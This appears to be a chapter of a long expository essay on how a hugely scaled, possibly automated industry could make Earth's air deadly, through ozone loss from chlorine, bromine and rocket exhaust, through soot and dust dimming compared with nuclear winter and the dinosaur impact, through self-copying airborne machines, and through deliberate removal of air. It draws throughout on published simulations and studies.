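### When oxygen was the pollutant

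Living things have changed the air with a waste product before. The early Earth's atmosphere contained practically no oxygen. By about 2.7 billion years ago, and possibly earlier, microbes had evolved a form of photosynthesis that splits water and releases oxygen. This led to the Great Oxidation Event, which Balbi and Frank date to between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago. Oxygen, which was poisonous to many of the microbes then alive, rose from less than one part per million to between 0.06% and 2% of the air.

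The microbes had no goal that involved the atmosphere and gained nothing from changing it, so their case is evidence that indifferent growth can transform a planet's air. The change was also very slow. Dissolved iron, volcanic gases and rocks on the seabed absorbed the oxygen for some 300 million years before much of it could build up. Oxygen rose well above 3% only after a second increase began about 750 million years ago. In a little over three years, the reference industry could split as much oxygen from water as the first rise added, even by the highest estimate.

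Some of the microbes that could not tolerate oxygen survived. Their descendants still live where oxygen does not reach, in deep mud, waterlogged soil and the guts of animals.

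## Destroying the ozone layer

The oxygen that early microbes released also gave the Earth its ozone layer. Ozone is oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of two. In the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 50 km up, ultraviolet light with wavelengths below about 240 nanometres (nm) splits ordinary oxygen molecules, and the loose atoms join other oxygen molecules to make ozone. Ozone absorbs longer wavelengths, up to about 310 nm, and breaks apart, releasing an oxygen atom. This atom usually forms ozone again within minutes, so the layer keeps turning ultraviolet light into heat. Occasionally the atom reacts with an ozone molecule instead, and both become ordinary oxygen.

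Each slice of the ozone layer absorbs a fixed share of the light that reaches it, so if the ozone were halved, the fraction getting through would rise to the square root of its previous value. With the Sun overhead, a drop from 300 to 150 Dobson units would raise that fraction from about 43% to 65% at 310 nm, from 4% to 21% at 300 nm, and from about one part in 90,000 to one in 300 at 290 nm. The shorter wavelengths would increase most in proportion, and they are also the most harmful because DNA absorbs them best.

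### How one atom destroys thousands of molecules

Chlorine destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O<sub>3</sub> → ClO + O<sub>2</sub>

ClO + O → Cl + O<sub>2</sub>

The ozone and a loose oxygen atom have become ordinary oxygen, and the chlorine atom can react again. Chemists often estimate that one chlorine atom destroys around 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a compound that sinks and washes out in rain. Nitric oxide (NO) works the same way, turning into nitrogen dioxide and back. Bromine is more destructive than chlorine because it spends less time locked up in harmless compounds. Scientists commonly count each bromine atom as equivalent to 60 chlorine atoms.

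Over the poles in early spring, the light is too weak to free many oxygen atoms, and a different cycle takes over in which two ClO molecules combine. This cycle requires very cold air, where reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles release chlorine from harmless compounds. This is how the Antarctic ozone hole forms.

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) reach the ozone layer because they hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere. Strong ultraviolet light then breaks them apart, freeing chlorine that destroys ozone. Most of the chlorine that people and the sea put into the air dissolves in rain within days or weeks, before it can rise that high. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, and to clean circuit boards. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of the danger in 1974, and in 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which went on to phase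 CFCs out.

### The world avoided

In *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (2009), Newman, Oman and colleagues, a team led from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, simulated a world without the warning or the treaty. They assumed that production of CFCs and similar bromine compounds grew by 3% a year from 1974, which was cautious because CFC production had been growing by 12–17% a year until then. Their model calculated chemistry, winds and temperatures together, because losing ozone cools the stratosphere and changes how air moves through it.

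By 2020 the simulated world had lost 17% of its ozone, and by 2065 it had lost 67%. The average column fell from about 315 Dobson units to 110, of which 27 were in the lower atmosphere. The polar holes lasted all year. For most of the period, ozone fell in proportion to the amount of chlorine and bromine. In the lower stratosphere over the tropics, however, it held fairly steady until about 2052 and then dropped almost to zero within six years. Air there had been rising faster and cooling as it rose, until it was cold enough for the surface reactions that cause the Antarctic hole to begin near the equator. With less ozone to absorb sunlight, the air cooled further and the loss sped up. A simpler model with different chemistry and physics produced the same collapse.

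In a simulation by Newman and colleagues, the UV index, which measures how strongly sunlight burns skin, rose to nearly 15 by 2040 and above 30 by 2065 at noon on a clear midsummer day at the latitude of Washington, DC. Anything above 10 counts as extreme. Fair skin that now burns in about 15 minutes would burn in five. Light at 280 nm became a billion times stronger, though it started from practically nothing. Weighted by its effect on DNA, ultraviolet light rose to more than six times its 1980 level.

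### A few hundred million tonnes

In the same simulation, chlorine in the stratosphere reached 29.6 parts per billion by 2050, with each bromine atom counted as 60 chlorine atoms. The same growth would bring it to about 47 parts per billion by 2065. One part per billion of chlorine throughout the atmosphere weighs 6.3 million tonnes, so reaching the 2065 level, which is enough to destroy two-thirds of the ozone, takes about 300 million tonnes. Most other changes to the air require far more material.

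| Change to the air | Mass added or removed (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds of the ozone lost | 0.3 of chlorine |
| About 5 °C of eventual warming from a strong synthetic gas | 0.3 of sulphur hexafluoride |
| Carbon dioxide too scarce for many crops | 590 of carbon |
| Carbon dioxide at 4% of the air | 300,000 of carbon dioxide |
| Oxygen on the coast as scarce as in La Rinconada | 530,000 of oxygen |

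Bromine could destroy the ozone layer in even smaller amounts. If it is 60 times as effective as chlorine, about 11 million tonnes would match the chlorine's effect. The true figure is probably higher, because some of bromine's effect depends on having chlorine to react with.

The world already makes around 90 million tonnes of chlorine a year, mainly for plastics and other chemicals, so the amount needed is little more than three years' output. The chlorine would have to reach the air in CFCs or equally durable compounds. CFC production peaked at roughly a million tonnes a year in the 1980s. Production at a thousand times that rate would supply enough chlorine in about six months, but the damage would take several years to appear because air takes that long to rise from the ground into the upper stratosphere.

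The ozone layer is in danger if an industry finds a durable chlorine or bromine compound convenient and has no reason to look for another. The reference industry cannot avoid giving off heat, but it could grow a millionfold without damaging the ozone layer if it used other solvents and refrigerants. Companies have replaced CFCs in nearly all their uses at modest cost.

### Rockets and burning satellites

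Rockets release exhaust directly into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out. Solid-fuel boosters emit chlorine, and kerosene engines emit soot, which warms the stratosphere and speeds up the reactions that destroy ozone.

In *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery*, Revell, Bannister and colleagues (2025) modelled two levels of launch activity in 2030. With 2,040 launches a year, about eight times the 258 orbital launches of 2024, ozone outside the polar regions fell by 0.29%. With 884 launches it fell by 0.17%, too small a loss to distinguish from natural variation in the model. Both losses are small, but the ozone layer has been recovering from CFCs by only about 0.3% a decade.

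Other estimates are lower. Ryan, Marais and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Rocket Launch and Space Debris Air Pollutant Emissions*, estimated the loss at 0.01%. Half of it came from chlorine and half from nitrogen oxides, which form when returning spacecraft heat the air around them. According to La Nación's *Megaconstelaciones espaciales representarán el 42% de la contaminación del sector en 2029*, a 2026 study from University College London projects a loss of only 0.02% by the end of the decade, partly because most satellites now launch on kerosene rockets, which release no chlorine. Much of the difference between estimates comes from assumptions about how many rockets will fly and what fuel they will burn. Revell and colleagues assumed about seven times as much chlorine as Ryan and colleagues did.

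Satellites also leave metal in the air when they burn up. According to *Global 3D rocket launch and re-entry air pollutant and CO2 emissions*, about 10% of the particles in the stratosphere already contain elements from spent satellites and rocket stages. Satellites are mostly aluminium, which turns into fine particles of aluminium oxide, or alumina. Alumina contains no chlorine, but chlorine already in the stratosphere can become active on its surface, so its effect should shrink as the old CFCs disappear. In June 2026 the specialists of the AIRL Working Group wrote in *The Atmospheric Impacts of Re-entry and Launch (AIRL)* that how these particles behave remains poorly understood, although satellite launches have increased tenfold in ten years.

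Companies now propose far larger fleets. In November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorised SpaceX to put up to a million data-centre satellites, called Starmind, into orbit. According to New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, each would generate up to 250 kilowatts, and the first must be working by November 2033. The whole fleet would produce up to 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> watts, about 1% of the world's present energy use. Blue Origin has also filed for an orbital data centre system. The astrophysicist Adam Becker called the million satellites "a fantasy" in KIOS's *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026), citing the difficulty of shedding heat in a vacuum.

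Daily Sabah's *SpaceX's Starmind* reports a University College London estimate that emissions from launches and re-entries would rise to roughly 70 to 150 times current levels if SpaceX built the fleet. Multiplying Ryan and colleagues' 0.01% by those factors gives an ozone loss of 0.7–1.5%. Applying Revell and colleagues' loss per launch to 70–150 times as many launches as in 2024 gives 2.6–5.5%. The higher range is probably too high for Starmind, because SpaceX's Starship burns methane and uses no solid fuel. Even 5.5% would be only slightly worse than the damage CFCs did at their peak in the 1990s.

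Alumina's effect on ozone is harder to extrapolate. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) cites a simulation in which 10,000 tonnes a year slightly weakened the Antarctic ozone hole, and contrasts that amount with Elon Musk's goal of 1 to 10 million tonnes a year. A satellite that is half aluminium produces nearly its own weight in alumina if it burns up completely. Revell and colleagues mention a study of cooling the planet with alumina, in which 5 million tonnes a year removed 10% of the ozone. If the loss is proportional, Musk's goal would remove 2–20%. This estimate could be much too high or too low, since particles from satellites may be much finer than those in the study, with more surface per tonne. The uncertainty is a reason to measure the effect before a million satellites come down, but the FCC dismissed concerns about burning satellites as "speculative".

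By Revell and colleagues' figures, it would take about 350,000 rocket launches a year with the same mix of fuels to destroy half the ozone. That is nearly 1,400 times the number in 2024, so an industry a thousand times today's size could come close if it kept using solid boosters.

### Skin and eyes

Ultraviolet light that burns skin increases slightly faster than ozone declines, so losing half the ozone would raise a summer UV index of 10 to about 23. People already live with nearly that much in the high Andes, where the index often passes 20 because there is less air overhead. Sunlight there contains less of the shortest ultraviolet wavelengths than it would under a thin ozone layer, so the comparison slightly understates the danger.

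Skin cancer would become much more common, and so would cataracts and snow blindness, a painful burn of the cornea that usually heals in a few days. Skin cancer now kills roughly 120,000 people a year. Even if that number rose tenfold, deaths from all causes would rise by only about 2%, and most of the added deaths would come late in life, after people have had children. Hats, clothes, sunglasses and staying indoors would prevent much of this harm.

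Without any ozone, sunlight would burn bare skin in seconds, and anyone outdoors would need to cover up completely and wear goggles. In 1993 German researchers flew bacterial spores on the Space Shuttle and exposed them to sunlight through filters that imitated ozone layers of different thicknesses. Unfiltered sunlight was nearly 1,000 times as damaging to the spores as sunlight on the ground.

Removing all the ozone is much harder than removing two-thirds. As the layer thins, the ultraviolet light that makes ozone reaches lower, denser air and produces more ozone there. Even the 27 Dobson units left in the lower atmosphere in the world-avoided simulation would stop more than 99.9% of light at 254 nm, the wavelength hospitals use to kill germs. Newman and colleagues kept lower-atmosphere ozone close to today's level instead of calculating it, so their simulation does not show how much would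 survive.

### Crops and plankton

*The Montreal Protocol protects the terrestrial carbon sink* (Young, Harper and colleagues, 2021) used models of vegetation and the carbon cycle to estimate how the extra ultraviolet light would affect plants. Without the treaty, plants and soils would hold 325–690 billion tonnes less carbon by the end of the century. That carbon would add 115–235 ppm of carbon dioxide to the air and warm the planet by 0.5–1 °C, on top of the warming from the CFCs themselves. Scientific American reports that by 2100 the simulated world had lost about 72% of its ozone and its vegetation was absorbing only 15% as much carbon as in a world with the treaty. The 15% appears to refer to the carbon that plants and soils gain each year after decay, because an equal drop in growth itself would have reduced stored carbon by much more than 690 billion tonnes.

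The estimate assumes that plants lose 3% of their mass for every 10% increase in UV-B, the ultraviolet light between 280 and 315 nm. Barnes, Robson and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental effects of stratospheric ozone depletion, UV radiation, and interactions with climate*, doubt that this rule holds for the 400% increase that Young and colleagues simulated. Applied linearly, the rule would mean that plants lose 120% of their mass, which is impossible. If the increases and losses both compound, the loss is about 40%. Barnes and colleagues add that plants can make sunscreen compounds and change their shape, which Young and colleagues did not account for.

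Most crop experiments have tested much smaller increases in UV-B. In a six-year field trial, Alan Teramura and colleagues at the University of Maryland grew soybeans under lamps that imitated a 25% loss of ozone. One variety yielded about a fifth to a quarter less in most years, while another often yielded more than usual. Farmers with time could therefore switch to hardier varieties. If losing half the ozone doubled or tripled the UV-B that harms plants, then by the compounding rule plants would grow 20–30% less. That would be enough to cause famine in poor countries, but about a third of the world's crop calories now go to animals, and people could eat much of that themselves.

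Seeds may be more vulnerable than leaves. To test whether ozone loss contributed to the extinction at the end of the Permian, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, grew dwarf pines for two months under lamps that gave up to 13 times today's UV-B. Every tree survived, but the seed cones shrivelled, and the trees became fertile again only after the researchers moved them outdoors. A grain harvest consists of seeds, so the same reaction in wheat would be disastrous. Wheat and rice have some protection because they mostly pollinate themselves inside closed flowers. The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody has grown the main food crops to harvest under the light of a world with two-thirds less ozone. A United Nations panel that assesses UV damage concludes in *Interactive effects of changes in UV radiation and climate on terrestrial ecosystems* that such light would probably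 exceed what most land species can tolerate.

Seawater partly shields marine life from UV-B, which penetrates a few metres into murky coastal water and perhaps 20 metres into the clearest ocean, while plankton can grow as deep as 100 metres. In 1990, researchers sailing back and forth across the edge of the Antarctic ozone hole found that plankton under the hole were growing at least 6–12% more slowly than those outside it. Fish eggs and larvae near the surface are also vulnerable. The collapse of fisheries would be a serious loss for the many coastal countries that rely on fish for protein, but food from the water supplies only about 2% of the calories people eat.

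### How long the damage would last

How quickly the ozone layer recovers depends mostly on the source of the chlorine. Once the chlorine is gone, ozone forms again within months to a few years. Chlorine from rocket exhaust sinks out of the stratosphere in several years, so the layer would largely recover within a decade of the last launch. CFCs in the lower atmosphere keep supplying new chlorine until they run out, and CFC-11 lasts about 50 years on average and CFC-12 about 100. If chlorine reached 47 parts per billion in 2065, as the world-avoided scenario implies, it would take about 140 to 270 years to fall to the peak it actually reached around 2002. Newman and colleagues expect stronger circulation to make CFCs break down somewhat faster.

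People could not easily shorten this, and they would have to make sure that the releases had stopped. After 2012, CFC-11 in the air declined more slowly than it should have. *Stratospheric ozone, UV radiation, and climate interactions* traces part of the excess CFC-11 to eastern China, where factories had probably started making and using the banned gas again.

People would thus have to feed themselves for generations under a thin ozone layer. Ordinary window glass stops nearly all UV-B, but greenhouses cover only about 1.3 million hectares, less than a thousandth of the world's cropland. At the yields of ordinary fields, these greenhouses would feed six or seven million people. Sheets of glass or treated plastic are cheap enough to cover far more land if people have years to do it. The ozone loss in the world avoided took decades to develop, but the reference industry could cause the same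 loss within about ten years.

Some open fields would probably also keep producing. In northern Europe, where the Sun stays low, the UV index now peaks at around 5 or 6. Tripling it would give 15 to 18, less than potatoes and quinoa already withstand in the Andes. Billions of people could still starve if harvests failed across the tropics, where the index would pass 30. But ozone loss alone could kill everyone only if crops failed at every latitude and in every greenhouse, and neither the simulations nor the experiments show losses close to that.

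## Filling the air with dust, soot and other particles

Fine particles can ruin harvests by blocking the visible light that crops need to grow, whereas ozone loss would let in too much ultraviolet light. These particles, familiar as dirty air, already kill an estimated 4.2 million people a year, according to Mongabay's *Aerosol pollution destabilizing Earth's climate and a threat to health* (2022). A layer of them high above the ground could kill many more by dimming the Sun over every field at once.

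Scientists measure the dimming by optical depth. NASA's *Aerosol Optical Depth* gives the rule, which in simplified form is

light reaching the ground = light above the air × e<sup>−τm</sup>,

where τ is the optical depth and m is the length of the light's path through the air, compared with a path straight down. With the Sun overhead, m is 1, and an optical depth of 1 leaves 37% of the direct beam, 2 leaves 14% and 3 leaves 5%. When the Sun is only 30 degrees above the horizon, the path is twice as long and an optical depth of 1 dims the beam as much as 2 would at noon in the tropics. According to IRI's *Measuring Aerosols*, a sky below 0.05 is clear, a sky at 1 is hazy, and anything above 2 or 3 means a very high concentration of particles.

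If 150 million tonnes of soot were spread evenly over the Earth, there would be 0.29 grams above each square metre. A gram of fine soot blocks the light falling on about 10 square metres, so the optical depth would be 0.29 × 10, or about 3, and about a twentieth of direct sunlight would get through.

The rule describes only the direct beam. Soot absorbs most of the light it intercepts. Droplets of sulphuric acid scatter light, mostly forwards, so much of it still reaches the ground as a white glare from the whole sky. At the same optical depth, a sooty sky is therefore much darker than one full of acid droplets.

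### Why height matters

Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere in about a week, according to *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth*, while soot in the stratosphere takes several years to come down. No rain falls in the stratosphere, and because the air there gets warmer with height, it hardly mixes up and down. For a steady source,

mass in the air = mass released per year × residence time in years,

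so a tonne released each year at an altitude where particles last two years does as much shading as 100 tonnes released near the ground.

Soot can also rise on its own, because sunlight heats the dark particles, which warm the air around them, and the warm air carries them up. Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 rose into the stratosphere this way, spread around the world and stayed for many months. The fires in each country sent at most a million tonnes of smoke that high, and only about 2% of it was soot.

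The next table shows how much of each kind of particle would keep the whole planet at an optical depth of 1. The figures follow from the size and density of typical particles and are accurate to within about a factor of two. Metal nanorods, which people have proposed for warming Mars, block outgoing heat instead of sunlight.

| Particles | Mass in the air (million tonnes) | Yearly supply if they last a week (million tonnes) | Yearly supply if they last two years (million tonnes) |
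|---|---|---|---|
| Soot | 50 | 2,600 | 25 |
| Sulphuric acid droplets | 250 | 13,000 | 125 |
| Rock dust, 2 micrometres across | 900 | 47,000 | 450 |
| Metal nanorods | 10 | 520 | 5 |

### From nuclear winter to the dinosaurs

Several groups have modelled wars and asteroid impacts that darken the sky, though nobody has modelled an industry that does. The results give a rough idea of how large an effect a given amount of particles would have.

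| Particles released (million tonnes) | Modelled effect |
|---|---|
| 5 of soot | 7% fewer calories from crops for five years |
| 47 of soot | Up to 50% fewer |
| 150 of soot | About 90% fewer in the third and fourth years |
| 1,500 of soot | Earth cools by 8–10 °C and land gets 65–80% less rain |
| 15,000 of soot | Sunlight below 1% of normal for almost two years |
| 2,000,000 of rock dust | No photosynthesis for about 620 days |

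The first three rows come from simulations of nuclear war in which burning cities produce the soot. The simulations feed a climate model's output into models of crops and fisheries. The smallest case is a war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons, and the largest is a war between the United States, Russia and their allies with 4,400. Even a 7% loss would be larger than any in United Nations records, which began in 1961.

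To estimate deaths from harvests, the modellers assume that countries stop trading food and that people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock. By the end of the second year, 255 million people would have starved in the smallest case and 5.3 billion in the largest, out of a 2010 population of 6.7 billion. These totals depend heavily on how people behave. With 47 million tonnes of soot, 2.5 billion starve under those assumptions, but there would be enough food for everyone if people ate all the livestock grain, wasted no food at home and shared evenly across the world. In the largest case, Australia does best because its wheat still grows, and about a billion people worldwide would have enough to eat.

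Much of the dispute about nuclear winter concerns how much soot would rise high enough to cool the climate. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a burning city in detail and found that most of the soot stayed too low to have much effect. Some of the nuclear-winter researchers replied that the team had picked a suburb with too little in it to burn. The US Congress asked for an independent review, but the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) did not settle the question. The committee did no modelling of its own, and found that researchers know little about how much fuel modern cities contain, how much soot burning it would produce, how high the smoke would rise and how much of it rain would remove on the way up.

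The National Academies also found that many older studies assumed far more warheads than countries now have, and that some assumed all of them would be fired, when about half is more likely. Their largest scenario for future work has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number used to calculate the figure of 150 million tonnes.

These doubts are mostly about fires in cities, and they matter less for an industry, which could keep releasing particles for decades. The effect of a given mass of particles in the stratosphere matters in both cases, but models disagree about that too. *Site of asteroid impact changed the history of life on Earth* gives 2–3 °C of global cooling for 200 million tonnes of soot, while nuclear-winter models typically give 7–9 °C for 150 million tonnes. If the lower estimate is closer, the harvest would shrink much less than the table suggests.

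Researchers have modeled heavier doses of soot to try to explain the extinction of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, when an asteroid about 10 km wide struck what is now Mexico. Soot found worldwide in rocks of that age implies that about 15 billion tonnes went into the air. NCAR's *Climate change from soot injections at the Cretaceous-Paleogene boundary* describes a simulation by Bardeen and colleagues in which that much soot cooled the land by as much as 28 °C and the oceans by 11 °C, and made it too dark for photosynthesis for almost two years. *On transient climate change at the Cretaceous−Paleogene boundary due to atmospheric soot* (Bardeen and colleagues, 2017) adds that living things would have had very few places to shelter.

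In *Chicxulub impact winter sustained by fine silicate dust*, Senel, Kaskes and colleagues (2023) blame powdered rock instead. They measured the grains in a deposit in North Dakota and found more fine dust than earlier researchers had assumed. In their model, the dust stayed in the air for 15 years, cooled the planet by as much as 15 °C and stopped photosynthesis for nearly two years. Soot and sulphur had weaker effects that lasted under six months, according to Senel in Discover's *Did a Dust Plume Kill the Dinosaurs*. In *Global climate change driven by soot at the K-Pg boundary*, Kaiho, Oshima and colleagues (2016) doubt there was any worldwide darkness and think that soot killed through cold at high latitudes and drought nearer the equator.

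Researchers disagree about which particles darkened the dinosaurs' world and how dark it got. A second year of darkness would matter less to people today than it did then, because grain stocks would run out within months. Survivors would need large private food stores or food made without sunlight.

### Smoke, dust and sulphur from ordinary industry

Fires and engines put about 8 million tonnes of soot into the air each year. Because soot stays in the air for only about a week, some 150,000 tonnes are there at any time. A thousandfold increase in emissions would keep 150 million tonnes in the air, as much as the largest nuclear war in the table would produce, and the optical depth would be about 3.

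Most of that soot would stay near the ground, where people would breathe it. Mixed through the lowest 2 km of air, it would average about 150 micrograms per cubic metre worldwide, similar to the total concentration of fine particles on a bad winter day in Delhi. Some of it might heat up and rise high enough to stay in the air much longer.

An industry of that size could hardly reach that point by burning things, though, because it would run out of fossil fuel within months. At ten to fifty times today's energy use, while fossil fuel lasted, the soot would give an optical depth of 0.03–0.15. That would be a grave health problem, but plants would still get most of their light. A well-run furnace also makes little soot, because soot is unburnt fuel.

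Mining has no such ceiling. People now extract roughly 100 billion tonnes of rock, ore, fuel and crops a year, and a thousand times as much would be equivalent to stripping 27 cm from all the world's land every year. Most quarry dust is coarse and falls within hours. But if one part in a thousand of the material became dust fine enough to travel, industry at that scale would release 100 billion tonnes of it a year, perhaps thirty times what deserts release. Desert dust now gives a global optical depth of about 0.03, so the total would be close to 1. The one part in a thousand is a guess, and spraying water on quarries or putting filters on crushers could make the fraction much smaller.

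Sulphur comes from burning coal and oil, and also from smelting copper, nickel and zinc, which would continue after industry gave up fossil fuels. Emissions are now somewhat under 100 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year. A thousandfold rise would in theory give an optical depth above 10, but crowded droplets merge into larger ones that shade less and fall sooner. The acid would probably do more harm than the shade. If that much sulphur fell evenly in the world's rain, the rain would be about as acidic as vinegar, and few crops would survive. Industry would have its own reasons to limit these emissions, because the acid would also destroy most outdoor machinery, and smelters already capture sulphur and sell it as acid.

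Sulphur in the stratosphere can cool the planet drastically. *Impact-induced initiation of Snowball Earth* models the effect of adding 200 billion tonnes of sulphur dioxide, the amount from a very large impact, to several different climates. The Earth cooled and recovered when the model started from the pre-industrial climate, but froze over completely when it started from the last ice age, with carbon dioxide at 190 ppm. An industry that had removed much of the carbon dioxide from the air could therefore freeze the Earth more easily. But 200 billion tonnes is over 2,000 years of emissions at today's rate, and the industry would have to lift it into the stratosphere.

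### Particles designed to float

Particles can warm a planet far more per tonne if someone chooses their shape to trap heat. In *Feasibility of keeping Mars warm with nanoparticles*, Ansari, Kite and colleagues (2024) calculated the effect of tiny rods of aluminium or iron, 9 micrometres long and about a sixtieth as wide. Each rod is roughly half as long as the infrared waves that carry heat away from Mars, so it acts as an aerial and strongly absorbs or scatters them, while most sunlight passes by. In the team's climate models, 160 milligrams of rods above each square metre warmed Mars by at least 30 °C, enough for ice to melt in summer in some places.

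That is about 23 million tonnes for the whole planet. Tonne for tonne, the rods are more than 5,000 times as effective as the best greenhouse gases. If each rod stayed up for ten years, keeping Mars warm would take 30 litres of rods a second. The metal needed would be about a thousandth of Earth's metal production. *A research roadmap for assessing the feasibility of warming Mars* (2026) estimates that warming the planet by 35 °C with carbon particles instead would take about 5 gigawatts. The reference industry uses four million times as much power. Nobody has yet shown in a laboratory, however, that carbon particles would have the right overall effect.

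Ansari and colleagues estimate that warming Mars substantially would take at least 20 milligrams of rods per square metre, which gives an optical depth of about 1 at the wavelengths where heat now escapes. The same density on Earth would take about 10 million tonnes. Earth loses much of its heat at similar wavelengths, and a cold, high layer of rods that blocked them could trap tens of watts per square metre. This estimate is rough because clouds and water vapour already block some of that heat, but it suggests that 10 million tonnes of rods could cause heating comparable to the reference industry's 39 W/m² of waste heat. It would take far more sulphur hexafluoride to trap as much heat.

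This seems unlikely to happen by accident. Ordinary factories don't emit metal rods of one particular length, and rain would remove any rods near the ground within weeks. Ansari and colleagues suggest that anyone who wanted to warm a planet strongly would choose this method, but an industry struggling to get rid of its own heat would want the opposite. The Mars work is evidence that a small mass of carefully chosen particles can transform a climate, but it is much weaker evidence of what careless industry does.

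### Machines that copy themselves in the air

In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) imagined floating machines, which he called aerovores or "gray dust", that would run on sunlight and build copies of themselves out of air. They would consist almost entirely of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, and would get their carbon from carbon dioxide.

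A smaller machine copies itself faster and blocks more sunlight for its weight, but ultraviolet light can break it. Freitas worked out that the smallest one able to survive long enough would have a radius of 275 nanometres, most of it a graphite shield, and would copy itself in about 46 minutes. Starting from one machine, the population would cover 1% of the sky in 1.85 days and all of it in 2.0 days. Instruments could first detect the dimming at 1% cover, about three and a half hours before full cover. At full cover, the machines would weigh 370 million tonnes and contain about 0.04% of the air's carbon. The air at ground level would be barely dustier than in an ordinary city.

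At that point the machines would start to shade each other, and their growth would no longer be exponential. Freitas calls this the "opacity brake". The machines would then take another 72 days to use up the rest of the carbon, but it would be too dark for crops within hours. Freitas's full cover is one optical depth, which still lets through 37% of direct sunlight, and at his rate of production the machines would add another optical depth every 46 minutes.

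His two-day estimate is probably too short, even for the machine he describes. At 185 W/m², the average sunlight reaching the ground over day and night, his formula for solar power gives a copying time of about 2.2 hours and full cover in nearly six days. Rain would make little difference, since it takes about a week to remove particles and the machines would multiply several times a day. But a reply posted in May 2000, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, objected that he had assumed a single radiation hit would disable a machine. Sturdier machines would need less shielding, so they could be smaller and faster.

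Freitas proposed catching the dust with robots that could not copy themselves. A million sites would each release 88 kg of these robots, which would carry pieces of an extremely fine net and sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day. Someone else in the same discussion was unconvinced, noting that the robots would also have to search every animal's lungs and presumably the Earth's entire surface.

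All of this depends on a machine that nobody knows how to build. Freitas himself says that making one from those four elements alone would be very difficult. Algae show that something can copy itself from carbon dioxide and light within a few hours, but they also need liquid water and minerals, which are scarce in the open air. If such machines were possible, they would be by far the quickest way to darken the sky, because their numbers would not depend on the size of the industry that released the first one.

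### When the supply stops

Every other kind of particle needs constant replacement. In *3D Global Climate Simulations of Synthetic Mars Warming*, Landefeld and Lesch (2026) simulated giving Mars a single dose of aluminium nanoparticles in place of its natural dust. The particles settled, and over a Martian year the planet averaged 3 °C colder than in a run with ordinary dust. The model also included a large sheet of ice that reflected sunlight, and Landefeld and Lesch could not fully separate its effect from that of the particle change. *A research roadmap for assessing the feasibility of warming Mars* calls the particles' lifetime the biggest uncertainty in the idea of using them to warm the planet, and notes that dust from global storms there fades in about three months.

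On Earth, ordinary industrial haze would clear about a week after the emissions ended, and a dark stratosphere would clear within several years. In Bardeen and colleagues' simulation, the upper air eventually cooled enough for its moisture to condense, which suddenly washed out all the remaining soot. People who survived that long would get their sunlight back, but they could not expect a similar recovery after a release of sulphur hexafluoride.

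The bad case is one in which particles have been masking warming and then clear. Haze from industry already cancels part of the warming from greenhouse gases, perhaps half a degree. An industry that needed a cool planet might do the same on purpose and on a larger scale, by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere while carbon dioxide kept building up. *A Fate Worse Than Warming* (2021) examines what would happen if people did this and then had to stop. The masked warming would arrive very quickly, which climate researchers call termination shock. Restarting the spraying within a few months could prevent it, but if a war or a severe solar storm had stopped the spraying, it might also prevent a restart.

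Suppose particles were cancelling the warming from 2,800 ppm of carbon dioxide, which traps 14 W/m² more heat than the air did in 1750. If the particles disappeared, the top 100 metres of the ocean would warm by about 1.5 °C in the first year, and the eventual warming would be 12 °C. If the whole industry had broken down, its waste heat would have ended too. But if the machines kept running and only stopped shading the Earth, perhaps because they had found another way to keep cool, people would face the full warming from both the waste heat and the greenhouse gases.

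### Whether machines need a clear sky

An industry indifferent to people would still have reasons to keep the air fairly clean. Soot with an optical depth of one would cut the output of solar panels by more than half, and dust settling on the panels would cut it further. Dust also wears out bearings and clogs radiators, and chip factories have to filter it from their air.

An industry's own need for sunlight would protect people only partly. A cold summer that barely affects a solar farm can ruin a harvest, so the owners of solar panels might accept a loss of light that farmers couldn't. A larger industry is also likely to depend less on sunlight at the ground. The reference industry would probably use fusion, fission or power beamed down from orbit as microwaves, which pass through fine dust almost unhindered. Its interest in a clear sky would therefore fade at about the size where its dust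 became a global danger.

Fouled equipment is a longer-lasting concern, because a fusion plant also has bearings and radiators. The owners have a reason to filter the dust from their mines and chimneys, since it lands on their own machines, but hardly any reason to care about particles 20 km up.

The owners of an industry powered by fusion might even want less sunlight to reach the Earth. To offset 39 W/m² of waste heat, they would have to block about a sixth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. This would be far better for people than the heat, and most crops could manage with a sixth less light. But chips work in hard frost and shed heat more easily in the cold, so owners who didn't care about harvests would have little reason to stop dimming while it was still warm enough to grow wheat.

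## Drying, thinning or removing the air on purpose

In the scenarios so far, people mostly die from side effects of industry. The owners of an automated industry might also change the air deliberately because it gets in their way. Air rusts steel, feeds fires, carries moisture into electronics, holds clouds that shade solar panels, and slows fast-moving objects. A side effect may stop before it becomes lethal, but owners who wanted to remove the air would continue past that point.

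### What machines might gain

Corrosion is the best measured of these costs. The usual estimate comes from NACE International's *NACE study estimates global cost of corrosion at $2.5 trillion annually* (2016), which puts the cost at about 3.4% of the world's economic output. Reliamag's *The Cost of Corrosion* notes that the estimate is for 2013 and combines studies from five countries, and that people often cite it loosely. The estimate also includes damage by acids and microbes, some of which would continue without oxygen. Fire costs much less, with direct losses of perhaps 0.1–0.2% of output in rich countries.

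Solar panels would gain more. Sunlight above the atmosphere averages 340 W/m² over the whole globe, day and night, but only about 185 W/m² reaches the ground because clouds and air absorb or reflect the other 46%. Clear skies everywhere would raise that to roughly 245 W/m², and removing the air as well would raise it to the full 340 W/m².

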